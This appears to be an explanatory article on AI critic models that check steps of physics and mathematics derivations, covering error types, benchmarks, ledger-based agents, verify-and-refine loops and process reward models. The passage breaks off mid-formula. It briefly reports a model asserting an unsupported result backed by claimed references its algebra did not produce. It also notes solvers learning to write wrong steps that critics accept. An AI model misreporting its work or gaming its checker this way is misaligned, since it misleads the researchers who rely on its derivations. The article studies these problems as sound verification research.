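# Using AI critics to check the intermediate steps of scientific reasoning

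## What a critic model does and why physics is hard to check

A critic is an AI model that reads a calculation or argument and judges which of its steps are wrong. The model that wrote it is called the solver. Many papers call the critic a verifier and the solver a generator. Language models can now write long derivations in mathematics and physics, often faster than a specialist can read them, and a critic does part of that reading.

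A problem from quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, illustrates the critic's job. Physicists draw a particle process as a diagram in which lines stand for particles and meet at vertices. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, asked models for the "superficial degree of divergence" of such diagrams, a number physicists use to judge whether a diagram's integral blows up at high momentum. In the theory used for this problem, every vertex joins two fermion lines and one vector line. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, began by counting line ends. Using $I$, $E$ and $V$ for the numbers of internal lines, external lines and vertices, it wrote $2I_e + E_e = 2V$ for the fermions and $I_A + E_A = V$ for the vector particles.

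A critic should accept the first relation and reject the second. An internal vector line also has two ends, so the correct relation is $2I_A + E_A = V$. The simplest diagram, in which a fermion emits a vector particle and reabsorbs it, confirms this. It has two vertices, one internal vector line and no external vector lines, but the solver's relation gives two internal lines. The rest of the solver's algebra is consistent with its premise, but the final formula is still wrong. In four dimensions, it makes the divergence grow by three powers of momentum with each added vertex instead of one.

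A critic's verdict is its decision to accept or reject. A step is one claim together with the earlier claims it rests on, so a critic that judges the final formula must also check the relation it depends on. Useful critics return more than a verdict. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) describes a method for training small models on physics in which the critic returns the number of the first wrong step, the kind of error and a written explanation. That critic had a reference solution for comparison, but a critic of new research does not.

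### Final answers and steps

Grading is simple when an answer key exists, because software can compare the solver's last line with the key. Much training in mathematics and programming works this way. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that many other tasks have no automatic check, and that human review costs more as the reasoning gets longer. Research has both problems. An open question has no answer key, so people can trust the result only if they trust the steps that led to it.

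Even with an answer key, a matching answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a correct answer to a grade-school math problem came with at least one wrong step. The best earlier result was 14.0% of correctly answered problems, and their best system reduced it to 3.4%.

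The same thing happens in current physics. Liu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for the central charge of a field theory, a number that in this case depends on a parameter λ. The model's last displayed line of algebra simplifies to a central charge of 2 for every λ. The model then wrote "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct λ-dependent formula, which its algebra had not produced. Across 39 models, a judge model placed 7.2% of correct answers in this class. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These rates are rough, because the judge's labels matched those of human experts on this question in only 73% of sampled cases.

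Such a lapse does little harm in a textbook exercise, but it matters more in research because later calculations reuse the intermediate results. A model also cannot recall an answer from the literature when the problem is new.

In an early study of step-level checking, Uesato and colleagues (2022) had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, but sound reasoning required step labels or a model that had learned to imitate them. A year later Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released 800,000 human step labels on harder mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step, and it picked out correct solutions more reliably than a model trained on final answers. OpenAI's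 *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* acknowledged that it was unknown whether the result would carry over to other fields. Human labels are expensive, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces the later use of labels that software constructs automatically and, in 2026, labels from formal verification tools. Over the same period researchers also turned to critics that write out their objections instead of giving a score.

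### Counting a critic's mistakes

A critic can accept a wrong step (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). In a hypothetical example, a critic reads 100 steps, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 16 (errors found) | 4 (false acceptances) | 20 |
| Correct steps | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

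Recall is the share of real errors that the critic finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Precision depends heavily on how often the solver errs. If the same critic reads 1,000 steps and only 20 are wrong, it still finds 16 errors but raises 98 false alarms, and precision drops to 14%. The same four terms apply when the critic judges whole solutions.

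### When checking is easier than solving

The case for critics rests largely on the idea that checking takes less ability than solving. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, contains two examples. Checking a completed Sudoku grid against the rules is quick, while completing it can take a long search. Someone who builds an integration problem by differentiating a known function can check the answer against that function without integrating anything. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the general reason. Any checker can be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one, so solving differs from checking in the amount of search it requires. For a derivation, the solver has to find a whole chain of deductions that holds together, while the critic only has to test the chain it is given.

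*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on competition mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged their own steps, and human experts labelled the same steps. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a critic that accepts every step unread will judge exactly as many steps correctly as the solver wrote correctly. The weaker critics in the study accepted nearly every step. The ranking of critics roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a critic needs some skill at solving the problems itself.

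The advantage also shrinks in situations that are common in physics. When a solver writes "it follows that" and skips the reasoning, the critic has to work out the missing steps itself, as the solver would. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)*, note that human experts often have to work through a long solution in detail before they can spot its errors. Other steps rest on a remembered formula, and checking one may take no less searching than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation that found no gap between how well models produce and check answers to factual questions, and another in which models seemed better at producing than at checking. The paper does not take the first result as proof that the gap is absent for facts.

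### How a physics derivation differs from a formal proof

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. Most physics derivations would fail that test, and physicists do not expect them to pass.

One reason physics is hard to check is that physicists drop terms they judge to be small, often without a bound on the error. Perturbation theory, one of their main tools, expands a quantity as a series in a small parameter. As Chung and colleagues explain, the series often diverges for every nonzero value of that parameter, and the usual error estimate is the size of the next term. Some effects, such as instantons, contribute exactly zero at every order of the series and can still matter. So a critic has to judge a step that drops terms by whether those terms are small in the problem at hand, not by the omission itself or by whether it is customary.

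Much of the information needed to answer that question is unwritten. A physicist who writes down a quantum field theory with conventional normalization knows that its coupling constant cannot be 1,000, because the theory would then reorganize into a different one. But physicists usually don't state the exact range in which the formulas hold.

Signs and numerical factors depend on conventions. Liu and colleagues had to rewrite ambiguous problems before they could grade them. In one problem, they had to specify the path of an analytic continuation, the orientation of a contour and the order of the basis elements. When a critic finds an unexpected minus sign, it must determine whether the solver made a mistake or changed convention, and whether the solver applied any new convention throughout the calculation.

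A physicist must also choose a model, meaning a theory that stands in for the real system. If the theory does not fit the system, every line of algebra can still be correct, and a proof checker would pass the derivation. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from recent papers in *Physical Review Letters*. The best of the six AI models tested scored 44 out of 100, and for most of the six, an unsuitable theory or formula accounted for about half of the errors. Stronger models have since replaced all six, so the scores are out of date, but rereading the algebra still will not reveal this kind of error.

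### Five kinds of error

**Calculation errors** are mistakes in carrying out a sound method. GPT-5.6-Terra, another OpenAI model, set up a problem about the Higgs mechanism correctly but overlooked the normalization of a field. As a result, its squared Higgs mass was twice the correct value, and its final coupling was also wrong.

In a **conceptual error**, the algebra is correct but the physics is wrong. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of derivations based on published theoretical physics, describes an example from string theory. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max found the right oscillation frequencies but took their sum to be the energy. The frequencies and the energy are defined using different time coordinates, so the model should have converted the sum using the factor given in the problem.

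**An omitted argument** is harder to see, because every formula on the page may be true. One PHYRD problem required two separate derivations of the paths of light rays in a slightly distorted spacetime. DeepSeek v4 Pro completed the first, but for the second it only wrote down the equation and asserted, without solving it, that the result would be the same. Whether this counts as an error depends on the labelling rule. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a critic whose training labels mark the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench, a common test of critics, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

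A model can give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem asks for. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, correctly derived a conserved charge in the normalization the problem specified. It then multiplied the result by the coupling $e$ to recover the conventional electric charge, which made its final answer wrong.

**A correct answer to the wrong question** may contain no false step. The solver gives $m^2$ when the problem asks for $m$, or works in four dimensions when the problem asks for a result in any number of dimensions. In *Physics-R1* (2026), an annotator sorted 100 wrong or partly wrong answers by Claude Sonnet to olympiad problems. In 30 of them the model answered a neighbouring part of the question, and in 10 it reasoned about an unrelated problem. A critic can catch this only if it has the original question and compares the answer with it.

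These kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues classify GPT-5.6-Luna's miscounted lines as a conceptual error, but another reader might call the mistake a calculation error of a factor of two. The distinction still matters because different errors respond to different remedies. Zhang and colleagues compared PHYRD answers written with and without symbolic-computation and retrieval tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. The two settings also differed in reasoning budget, so the tools may not explain the entire drop.

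### What the strongest models still get wrong

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published QFT-Bench, a benchmark of 75 quantum field theory problems ranging from hard graduate exercises to early research level. Each problem has a closed-form answer. GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75. Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models each missed one, and twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 50.7%.

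Computer algebra software alone could not grade even these final answers. SymPy confirmed only 68% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, and a judge model, Claude Opus 5, accepted the rest as equivalent to the reference. The judge agreed with human experts on the correctness of 98% of a sample of 60 responses, so the scores are probably roughly accurate.

A judge model also sorted the wrong answers by cause:

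| Cause of the wrong answer | Stronger half of the models | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual error | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation error | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Familiar result substituted | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instructions not followed | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Conceptual errors make up a much smaller share of the stronger models' errors, and substituted textbook results make up a larger share. The last row includes answers to a different question as well as answers that lacked the required box. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 found both vacuum states of a supersymmetric theory but lost the mark for formatting. The column for the stronger half describes the very best models poorly, because most of its errors come from models ranked below them. The twelve models that scored above 95% got only about 20 of their 900 answers wrong.

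QFT-Bench has no category for omitted arguments, because its accuracy score depends only on the final answer. PHYRD also grades the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 98.7% of QFT-Bench correctly, fully solved 43 (68%) of the 63 PHYRD problems that ask for the derivation of a published result. The problems differ and each has several parts, so the two scores do not measure the same thing. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, Zhang and colleagues classed four as conceptual errors, seven as calculation errors and 20 as incomplete or unsupported, so a critic checking the work of a solver this strong will more often have to notice a missing argument than a false equation.

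## Building checks into a multi-step calculation

To detect a missing argument, a critic needs a record of what each step depends on. An ordinary chat transcript makes these dependencies hard to find because it mixes assumptions, false starts and corrections. Nobody can point to one step, revise it and see what else must change. Systems that build checks into long calculations therefore tend to start by specifying how the solver writes down its work.

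In *Solver Agent*, Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe such a system for theoretical physics. They used it to obtain new results in F-theory, a branch of string theory that encodes much of the physics in the geometry of extra dimensions, and the system produced the entire proof of one of their theorems. The main solver, a language model, plans the calculation and delegates computations to other models, which run code in isolated environments. Further models act as critics, and all the models communicate through a shared record called the ledger.

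### What the solver writes down

The ledger is append-only, so a model can add entries but cannot delete them. Each entry has a type, a status, a short summary, a full text and a list of the earlier entries it depends on. There are eleven types:

| Written by | Entry types |
|---|---|
| Main solver | Assumption, derivation, result, correction, final answer |
| Computing models | Symbolic computation, numerical computation, Calabi–Yau analysis (geometry software for string theory), reference lookup |
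| Critics | Verification |
| Researcher | Follow-up |

A derivation entry contains reasoning in prose. A computation entry records the task, the code and the output. A result entry interprets that output and must cite the computation. A reader can trace these declared dependencies from any conclusion back to the computations and assumptions behind it.

Before deriving anything, the main solver has to record its definitions, its conventions, the range in which it expects the result to hold and, if the problem is ambiguous, which reading it chose. These entries help a critic tell a sign error from a change of convention. As Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge, the solver may still make a choice without noticing, which leaves a critic no entry to examine.

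The line-counting mistake by GPT-5.6-Luna shows how the parts fit together. If the model had worked in such a ledger, the record could have looked like this:

| Entry | Type | Content | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumption | Every vertex joins two fermion lines and one vector line | – | Accepted |
| 2 | Derivation | $2I_e + E_e = 2V$ | 1 | Accepted |
| 3 | Derivation | $I_A + E_A = V$ | 1 | Rejected |
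| 4 | Derivation | Formula for the divergence | 2, 3 | Superseded |
| 5 | Verification | Entry 3 fails for a diagram with two vertices and one internal vector line | 3 | – |
| 6 | Correction | $2I_A + E_A = V$ | 1 | Accepted |
| 7 | Correction | New formula for the divergence | 2, 6 | Accepted |
| 8 | Final answer | The formula in entry 7 | 1, 2, 6, 7 | Awaiting review |

### Checking one step

Entry 5 comes from the step critic. The main solver calls this critic only for steps it considers pivotal. The critic receives only the entry under review and the full text of the entries it cites, not the solver's plans or earlier attempts.

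The critic first restates the claim in its own terms and checks whether the cited entries support it. It then tries to verify the claim independently with its own computer algebra and numerical tools, either by deriving the result another way or by testing it on special and boundary cases. It gives a verdict with a justification and any counterexample it has found.

The independent check matters a good deal. Suppose the solver had thought the line count too trivial to submit and had sent the critic only entry 4. Its formula follows from entries 2 and 3, so a critic that only compared the claim with its cited support would accept it. To find the error, the critic would have to try the formula on an actual diagram or derive it from scratch.

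After a rejection, the main solver must add a correction and redo all work that depended on the rejected entry. The declared dependencies identify this work. Here, entry 4 must be redone, but the fermion count in entry 2 can stay. This only works if the declarations are complete. If the solver had used the vector count for entry 4 without citing it, nothing in the record would show that entry 4 had to be redone.

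### Reviewing the whole solution

When the main solver has a final answer, it adds a final-answer entry and submits the entire ledger to a second critic. This critic works backwards from the answer to the problem statement. It checks that the cited entries support each derivation, that no step is missing and that nothing still relies on superseded material. It also looks for assumptions that the solver introduced or strengthened without recording them, and it recomputes some key quantities. If the critic rejects the solution, the system withholds the answer, and the critic returns a list of issues, each with the entry concerned and the correction required. Any change to an approved solution cancels the approval.

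The second review can catch cases where the solver skipped a case or answered a related question instead of the one asked. The step critic cannot detect these errors because it reads only one entry and its dependencies.

Fluid dynamics offers some evidence that a later check can catch errors an earlier one missed. *AI CFD Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that runs flow simulations. A reviewer loop checks each simulation, and then a separate model that can read images checks the physics. In four production runs, 21 faulty simulations finished without crashing and passed the reviewer loop. The image-reading model caught 7 of them and missed the other 14.

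Morgensztern and colleagues write that an accepted verdict does not certify that a step is true, and that the critics can miss a defect the solver also missed. An argument can also be flawed even when its record is tidy. In their experience, the system was less likely than an ordinary chat interface to claim results it did not have, and better at spotting inconsistencies in their own prompts, but they did not test this on a benchmark. They still found human oversight essential to guide the project and to judge whether the results made physical sense.

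### Two other ways to divide an argument

In Solver Agent, the solver declares its dependencies as it works. A finished proof or paper usually lacks these declarations, so someone has to add the structure afterwards.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary language, and names the other modules it uses. Modules may not depend on each other in a circle. A critic then reads each module separately. It takes the conclusions of the cited modules as given, but must check that the proof meets their premises before using those conclusions. Critics that read this closely also object to typos and harmless ambiguities, so another model, the calibrator, decides which objections are serious enough to count.

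In one of their examples, from an olympiad problem, an early proposition showed that a certain set cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of the set have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but violates the second. The two statements can be pages apart in a long proof, but the rewriting put them side by side, and the critic detected the difference.

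All the tests of the method come from mathematics, and in each one the comparison was a critic of the same model that read the original text:

- On the competition problems of Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. The modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.
- On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, where expert referees had identified 24 errors, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%. The ordinary critic found 54% with a precision of 76%. With so few errors, the difference comes to about three.
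- On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, roughly 40% of the known errors still escaped after eight runs. The critic here was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

Rewriting the proof seems to account for part of the gain. A critic that read the rewritten proof in a single pass did better than one that read the original, though not as well as the full method. But the model may alter the argument as it rewrites, for example by filling a gap that the critic should have found. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk with an optional loop in which a model compares the two versions and patches the differences. They expect the approach to work in other sciences but have not tried it there. A physics version would at least have to list approximations and their range of validity among the premises.

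*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues) keeps the argument's original wording and treats the argument as a graph in which each step is linked to the steps it depends on. The critic checks each step after the steps it depends on, and stops at the first error. The user chooses how large a unit the critic reads at a time and how much of the earlier argument it sees.

Critics did very well on arithmetic when they checked small units with little context. Fang and colleagues built triangles of numbers in which each row holds the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, then changed one digit in about half of the triangles. A triangle that starts from eight numbers takes 28 additions. They scored critics from 0 to 100 by combining the share of correct triangles the critic accepted with the share of faulty triangles where it located the first error. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored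 49.5 when it read the whole calculation at once and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time with only the two numbers involved.

For solutions in ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues switched to checking whole paragraphs and showed the critic all the earlier paragraphs it had accepted. On olympiad problems from ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-32B then located the first error in 55.0% of flawed solutions, up from 22.4%. But it also accepted only 79.9% of correct solutions, down from 90.0%, so some of the gain came from the critic being stricter. A rival method that first extracts the minimal premises of each step scored lower in all six available comparisons. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the extraction, which is unreliable when the text is loosely written. The critics date from 2024, and a stronger model that can follow a long argument may gain less from having it divided.

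A physics derivation contains both explicit algebra and arguments in words. It would be natural to check the algebra line by line, and to give the critic the whole passage when the solver argues in words that an approximation holds.

### What happens after the critic objects

A critic can stop at the first error in a benchmark that only tests whether it can locate that error, but a solver that has to repair its work needs feedback on the other errors too. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a critic that keeps checking after it finds an error. It distinguishes critical errors, which break the logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the critic skips everything that relies on it but still checks independent parts of the proof. After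 a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and continues checking.

Their pipeline for olympiad mathematics runs as follows:

1. The solver writes a solution.
2. The solver reviews and improves it, which also gives the model a second budget of reasoning.
3. The critic reads the solution step by step and writes a report of its errors and gaps.
4. Optionally, a model reviews the report and deletes objections that are mistaken.
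5. The solver revises the solution, and the process returns to the third step.
6. The system accepts the solution if it passes five critic runs out of five. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist.

The builder of such a loop has to decide how many steps to check. Solver Agent checks only pivotal steps, which saves time, but the solver chooses those steps, and overlooking an error in a step doesn't make the solver more likely to choose it. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, one of the systems that check more. In Danus, several solvers work in parallel and share a graph of established facts, and an independent critic reviews the entries. Checking every step takes more computing time and also produces more false alarms. If a critic wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of flawless 100-step derivations.

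The critic's reply can also take several forms. A bare rejection doesn't show the solver what to change. A written reason is more useful, but the solver must judge whether it is right. A counterexample is easier to settle because the solver can usually check it in a few lines. The critic could also supply the repair, but Huang and Yang forbid this and have it act only as a verifier. One advantage is that the critic checks every repair the solver makes, whereas nothing else would check a repair the critic wrote itself. If the solver disagrees with an objection, Huang and Yang encourage it to rewrite the passage more clearly.

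Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, built on its Gemini Deep Think model, adds a reviser to the generator and verifier to make repairs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes this loop and reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose human solutions were unpublished at the time. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the loop continues until the agent reaches a reliable conclusion. The physicist Stephen Hsu used a similar generate-and-verify protocol for a physics paper that later drew criticism.

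Revising a solution keeps the parts that were right, but it can preserve a bad idea. Barkallah and colleagues cite work on a failure called the "Cognitive Well", in which the critic overlooks the same basic mistake in a whole family of candidate proofs. The remedy was to extract individual lemmas and check them in a fresh context. Another option is to start from scratch, as Huang and Yang do by running their entire procedure several times independently.

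A third option, between revising and restarting, is to discard only the latest step and generate another. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, warn against trusting the critic too much when doing this. If a search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions, a wrong step that the critic overrates can displace the correct alternatives. Their method accepts a proposed step with a probability that rises with its score and tries up to five candidates before choosing among them. It builds several solutions this way and takes the most common final answer. Averaged across their tests with small models, it was more accurate than the standard methods they compared it with. The final vote requires a short answer that a program can compare, which many research derivations do not produce.

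The stopping rule determines what an accepted solution means. Requiring five passes out of five reduces the chance that an error slips through on one careless reading, but it also makes it harder for a correct solution to pass. A critic that wrongly rejects a correct proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, if the readings were independent. Huang and Yang accept these wrong rejections because their solver gets many attempts. A system also needs a way to stop without an answer, or it will keep revising until something gets past the critic.

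With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a separate evaluation, the same models earned between 21% and 38% of the marks when each wrote 32 solutions and submitted the one it judged best. The pipeline also gave the models different instructions and more time to reason, so the comparison doesn't show how much the critic helped. Huang and Yang say that their critic rarely misses a critical error, but they did not measure how often.

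### How a critic's mistakes limit the loop

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees for this kind of loop. In the paper's model, a solver proposes one step at a time, and a critic accepts or rejects each one. If the critic rejects a step, the solver tries that step again. After too many rejections, the system stops and outputs "I don't know".

Suppose the solver gets each step right with probability at least $\alpha$, provided all earlier steps are correct. Without a critic, its chance of completing $L$ steps correctly may be as low as $\alpha^L$, which is about one in a million for $\alpha = 1/2$ and $L = 20$. With a perfect critic and up to ten independent attempts at each step, the solver would finish correctly 98% of the time.

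Real critics make mistakes, and the theorem treats the two kinds separately. Let $\gamma$ be the share of problems on which the solver reaches the success rate $\alpha$ at every step. Let $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ be the error rates that result from the critic's false acceptances and false alarms, and let $\delta$ be a small allowance for bad luck. Then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong derivation}) \le \varepsilon_s$$

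$$\Pr(\text{“I don't know”}) \le (1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta$$

False alarms, where the critic rejects a correct step, reduce the number of answers the system gives. Even with a weak solver, the system outputs a wrong derivation only if the critic accepts a wrong step.

$\varepsilon_s$ refers to whole problems and to the steps that come up while the loop is running, so it is not the share of wrong steps that a critic accepts on a test set. The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a solver is right half the time and a critic accepts 5% of wrong steps and all correct ones. About 4.8% of accepted steps are then wrong. If the errors are independent, a 20-step derivation contains at least one wrong step 62% of the time.

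False alarms can make this worse. If the critic in the example also rejects 20% of correct steps, the solver has to make more attempts, which gives wrong steps more chances to be accepted, and the figure rises from 62% to 70%. Balcan and colleagues warn that an unjustified rejection may also lead the solver to make kinds of errors it would not otherwise have made. Records of a perfect critic at work would not include these errors, so the researchers recommend training the critic on the steps the solver proposes in response to the critic's own verdicts.

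The theorem assumes that the critic can judge a step from the problem and the steps before it. That is doubtful for some physics problems. A term that looks negligible in step 3 may matter in step 12, when the solver divides by a small quantity. The theorem also assumes that correct steps make progress, but Fadeeva and colleagues observed that steps that merely restate the problem can earn high correctness scores. Their method therefore combines the critic's score with a separate estimate of whether the solution is still likely to reach the right answer.

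### Removing the reviewer from a physics agent

Running the same agent without its critic directly tests what the critic contributes. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Physics Supernova* with an agent for olympiad physics built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent can call a reviewing tool that locates faulty expressions and classifies the likely error. On the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, which human experts graded, the agent averaged 23.5 points out of 30 over five runs. Without the reviewer it averaged 22.4. The standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference is probably real, but it rests on only three problems. Removing the reviewer lowered the score on all three, with the largest drop on the hardest, from 6.08 to 5.54 out of 10.

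*PHYSICSEVAL* (Siddique, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison on 1,962 textbook problems. Six models solved the problems under four conditions: no review, one check of their own work, objections from one other model, and objections from three small models with a fourth filtering out mistaken objections. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the solutions against reference answers on a 100-point scale.

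For OpenAI's o4-mini, the results were modest:

| Condition | Effect on o4-mini |
|---|---|
| No review | Average score of 85.9 |
| Checks its own work | Falls to 84.6 |
| One reviewer | No significant change overall; completeness and clarity get worse |
| Three reviewers and a filter | Rises to 86.8 |

The rise in the last row is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.04), but Siddique and colleagues tested many comparisons, so it is weak evidence on its own. Averaged over all six models, three reviewers and a filter gave the highest scores at every level of difficulty, with a gain of about two points on hard problems. Results varied widely by model. On hard problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus rose from 80.1 to 87.6, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from 55.2 to 52.1. Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini also did worse at every level of difficulty after checking their own work.

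The reviewers in this test were mostly smaller than the models they reviewed, which may explain why they helped so little. A solver that already scores 86 also leaves little to correct, and each unnecessary objection can lead it to change something that was right. Neither experiment gave the version without a reviewer equal computing time, so some of the gains may come from the extra reasoning.

A program that recomputes results made a larger difference in *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework with Gold-Anchored QLoRA, Task-Aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). It raised accuracy on 274 physics questions by about nine percentage points compared with a vote among five answers from the same model. The program intervened on only 43 questions. It corrected 26 or 27 wrong answers, depending on how the solver had been trained, and made two correct answers wrong. It acts only on physical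 relations that its designers built in.

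## Choosing or training the critic

The critic in Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline is a general language model with a prompt that explains what to look for. A research group can also train its own critic. This takes many solutions labeled to show which steps are wrong, but it can produce a small model that scores solutions quickly. Developers also use critics to train solvers, and a solver can then learn to write wrong steps that its critic accepts.

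### Three types of critic

*PRISM* (2026) includes a prompt that turns a general model into a step critic. The model receives the problem, the numbered steps and the proposed answer. For each step it returns a note of at most twelve words and a score: +1 if the step is correct, −1 if it is wrong or depends on a wrong step, and 0 if it is correct but doesn't advance the solution. For GPT-5.6-Luna's line count, a good critic would give the fermion relation +1 and the vector relation −1, with a note on the latter such as "internal vector lines have two ends". It would also give the final formula −1 because it depends on the vector relation.

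A process reward model returns only a number for each step, with no explanation of what to repair. In a common design, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small network that estimates the probability that a step is correct. The model scores every step in one pass, so running it on many solutions takes little compute. To rank whole solutions, the user has to combine the step scores, and the result depends on the rule used. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.9 if only the last step counts, 0.2 if the lowest score counts, and 0.16 if the user multiplies the scores.

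Other critics learn to write a critique before they give a verdict. The critic in *GPRM* (2026) analyses whether later steps use a step properly, whether the step still addresses the problem, and whether its logic and calculation are correct. Seeing the later steps could help in physics, where a term neglected in one step may matter in a later one. But the critic can't score a step without the later ones, so a solver that is still choosing its next step must first extend each candidate into a complete solution.

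| Type of critic | Cost of setting it up | Cost of each check | What the solver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Writing and testing a prompt | Often hundreds of words of output | Verdicts and reasons |
| Process reward model | Step labels and training | One pass through a model, often a small one | A score for each step |
| Model trained to write a critique | Labels and training, sometimes with expert grades for the critiques | Often hundreds of words of output | Verdicts and reasons |

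*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how reasoning before a verdict affects accuracy and token use. The task was easier than checking steps, because the models only compared a final answer with a reference answer. xVerify-8B, which gives its verdict in a single token (a word or part of a word), judged 55.6% of the physics answers correctly. SCI-Verifier-8B, which was trained to reason briefly first, judged 79.6% correctly and used about 490 tokens per verdict across all subjects. The two models also had different training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But Zheng and colleagues also ran the same general models with and without reasoning, and the models were more accurate with it.

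A prompted general model is the sensible first choice of critic for a physics derivation. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites ProcessBench's finding that process reward models did worse than prompted general models outside their training data, and most process reward models are trained on mathematics. Training a critic makes more sense for a group that has thousands of similar solutions to rank or wants to train a solver.

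### Where step labels come from

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the human annotators who labeled Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 steps stopped at the first error in each solution. The labels therefore leave out useful information about whether a later step corrected the error.

If a problem has a known answer, software can produce labels without human annotators. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution $N$ times. If $M$ of these continuations reach the known answer, the step's score is

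$$c = \frac{M}{N}$$

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) treats a step as potentially correct if its score is above zero. A hypothetical example with eight continuations per step shows how this rule can go wrong:

| Step | Continuations that reach the answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fermion count | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| The wrong vector count | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
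| A correct step in a much harder problem | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

In two continuations from the vector count, the model tries the relation on a simple diagram, notices the missing line end and corrects the mistake, so the wrong step gets the label "correct". In the last row, the step is fine, but the model cannot finish the problem.

Both labels are wrong because, as *SCAN* (2025) explains, the score estimates how likely the completing model is to reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of reaching the answer from a correct step in a hard problem, and the same chance of repairing a wrong step in another problem. If one success in eight continuations is enough for the label "correct", each step gets that label 57% of the time. Changing the threshold cannot separate the two steps, and running more continuations would only estimate the same 10% more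 precisely.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that the labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. To address this, it uses another model to look for continuations that corrected the step, and lowers the step's score accordingly.

The method also takes a lot of computing. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes a run with eight continuations for each of about a million steps, which took 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 83 seconds per step. A binary search can reduce the amount of computing. The software tests the middle step of a wrong solution and, if some continuations still succeed, looks for the first error in the second half. A 32-step solution then needs about five tests instead of 32.

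Gan and colleagues build repairs into the critic itself. For each step, their model estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability that the derivation is valid after step $t$ is

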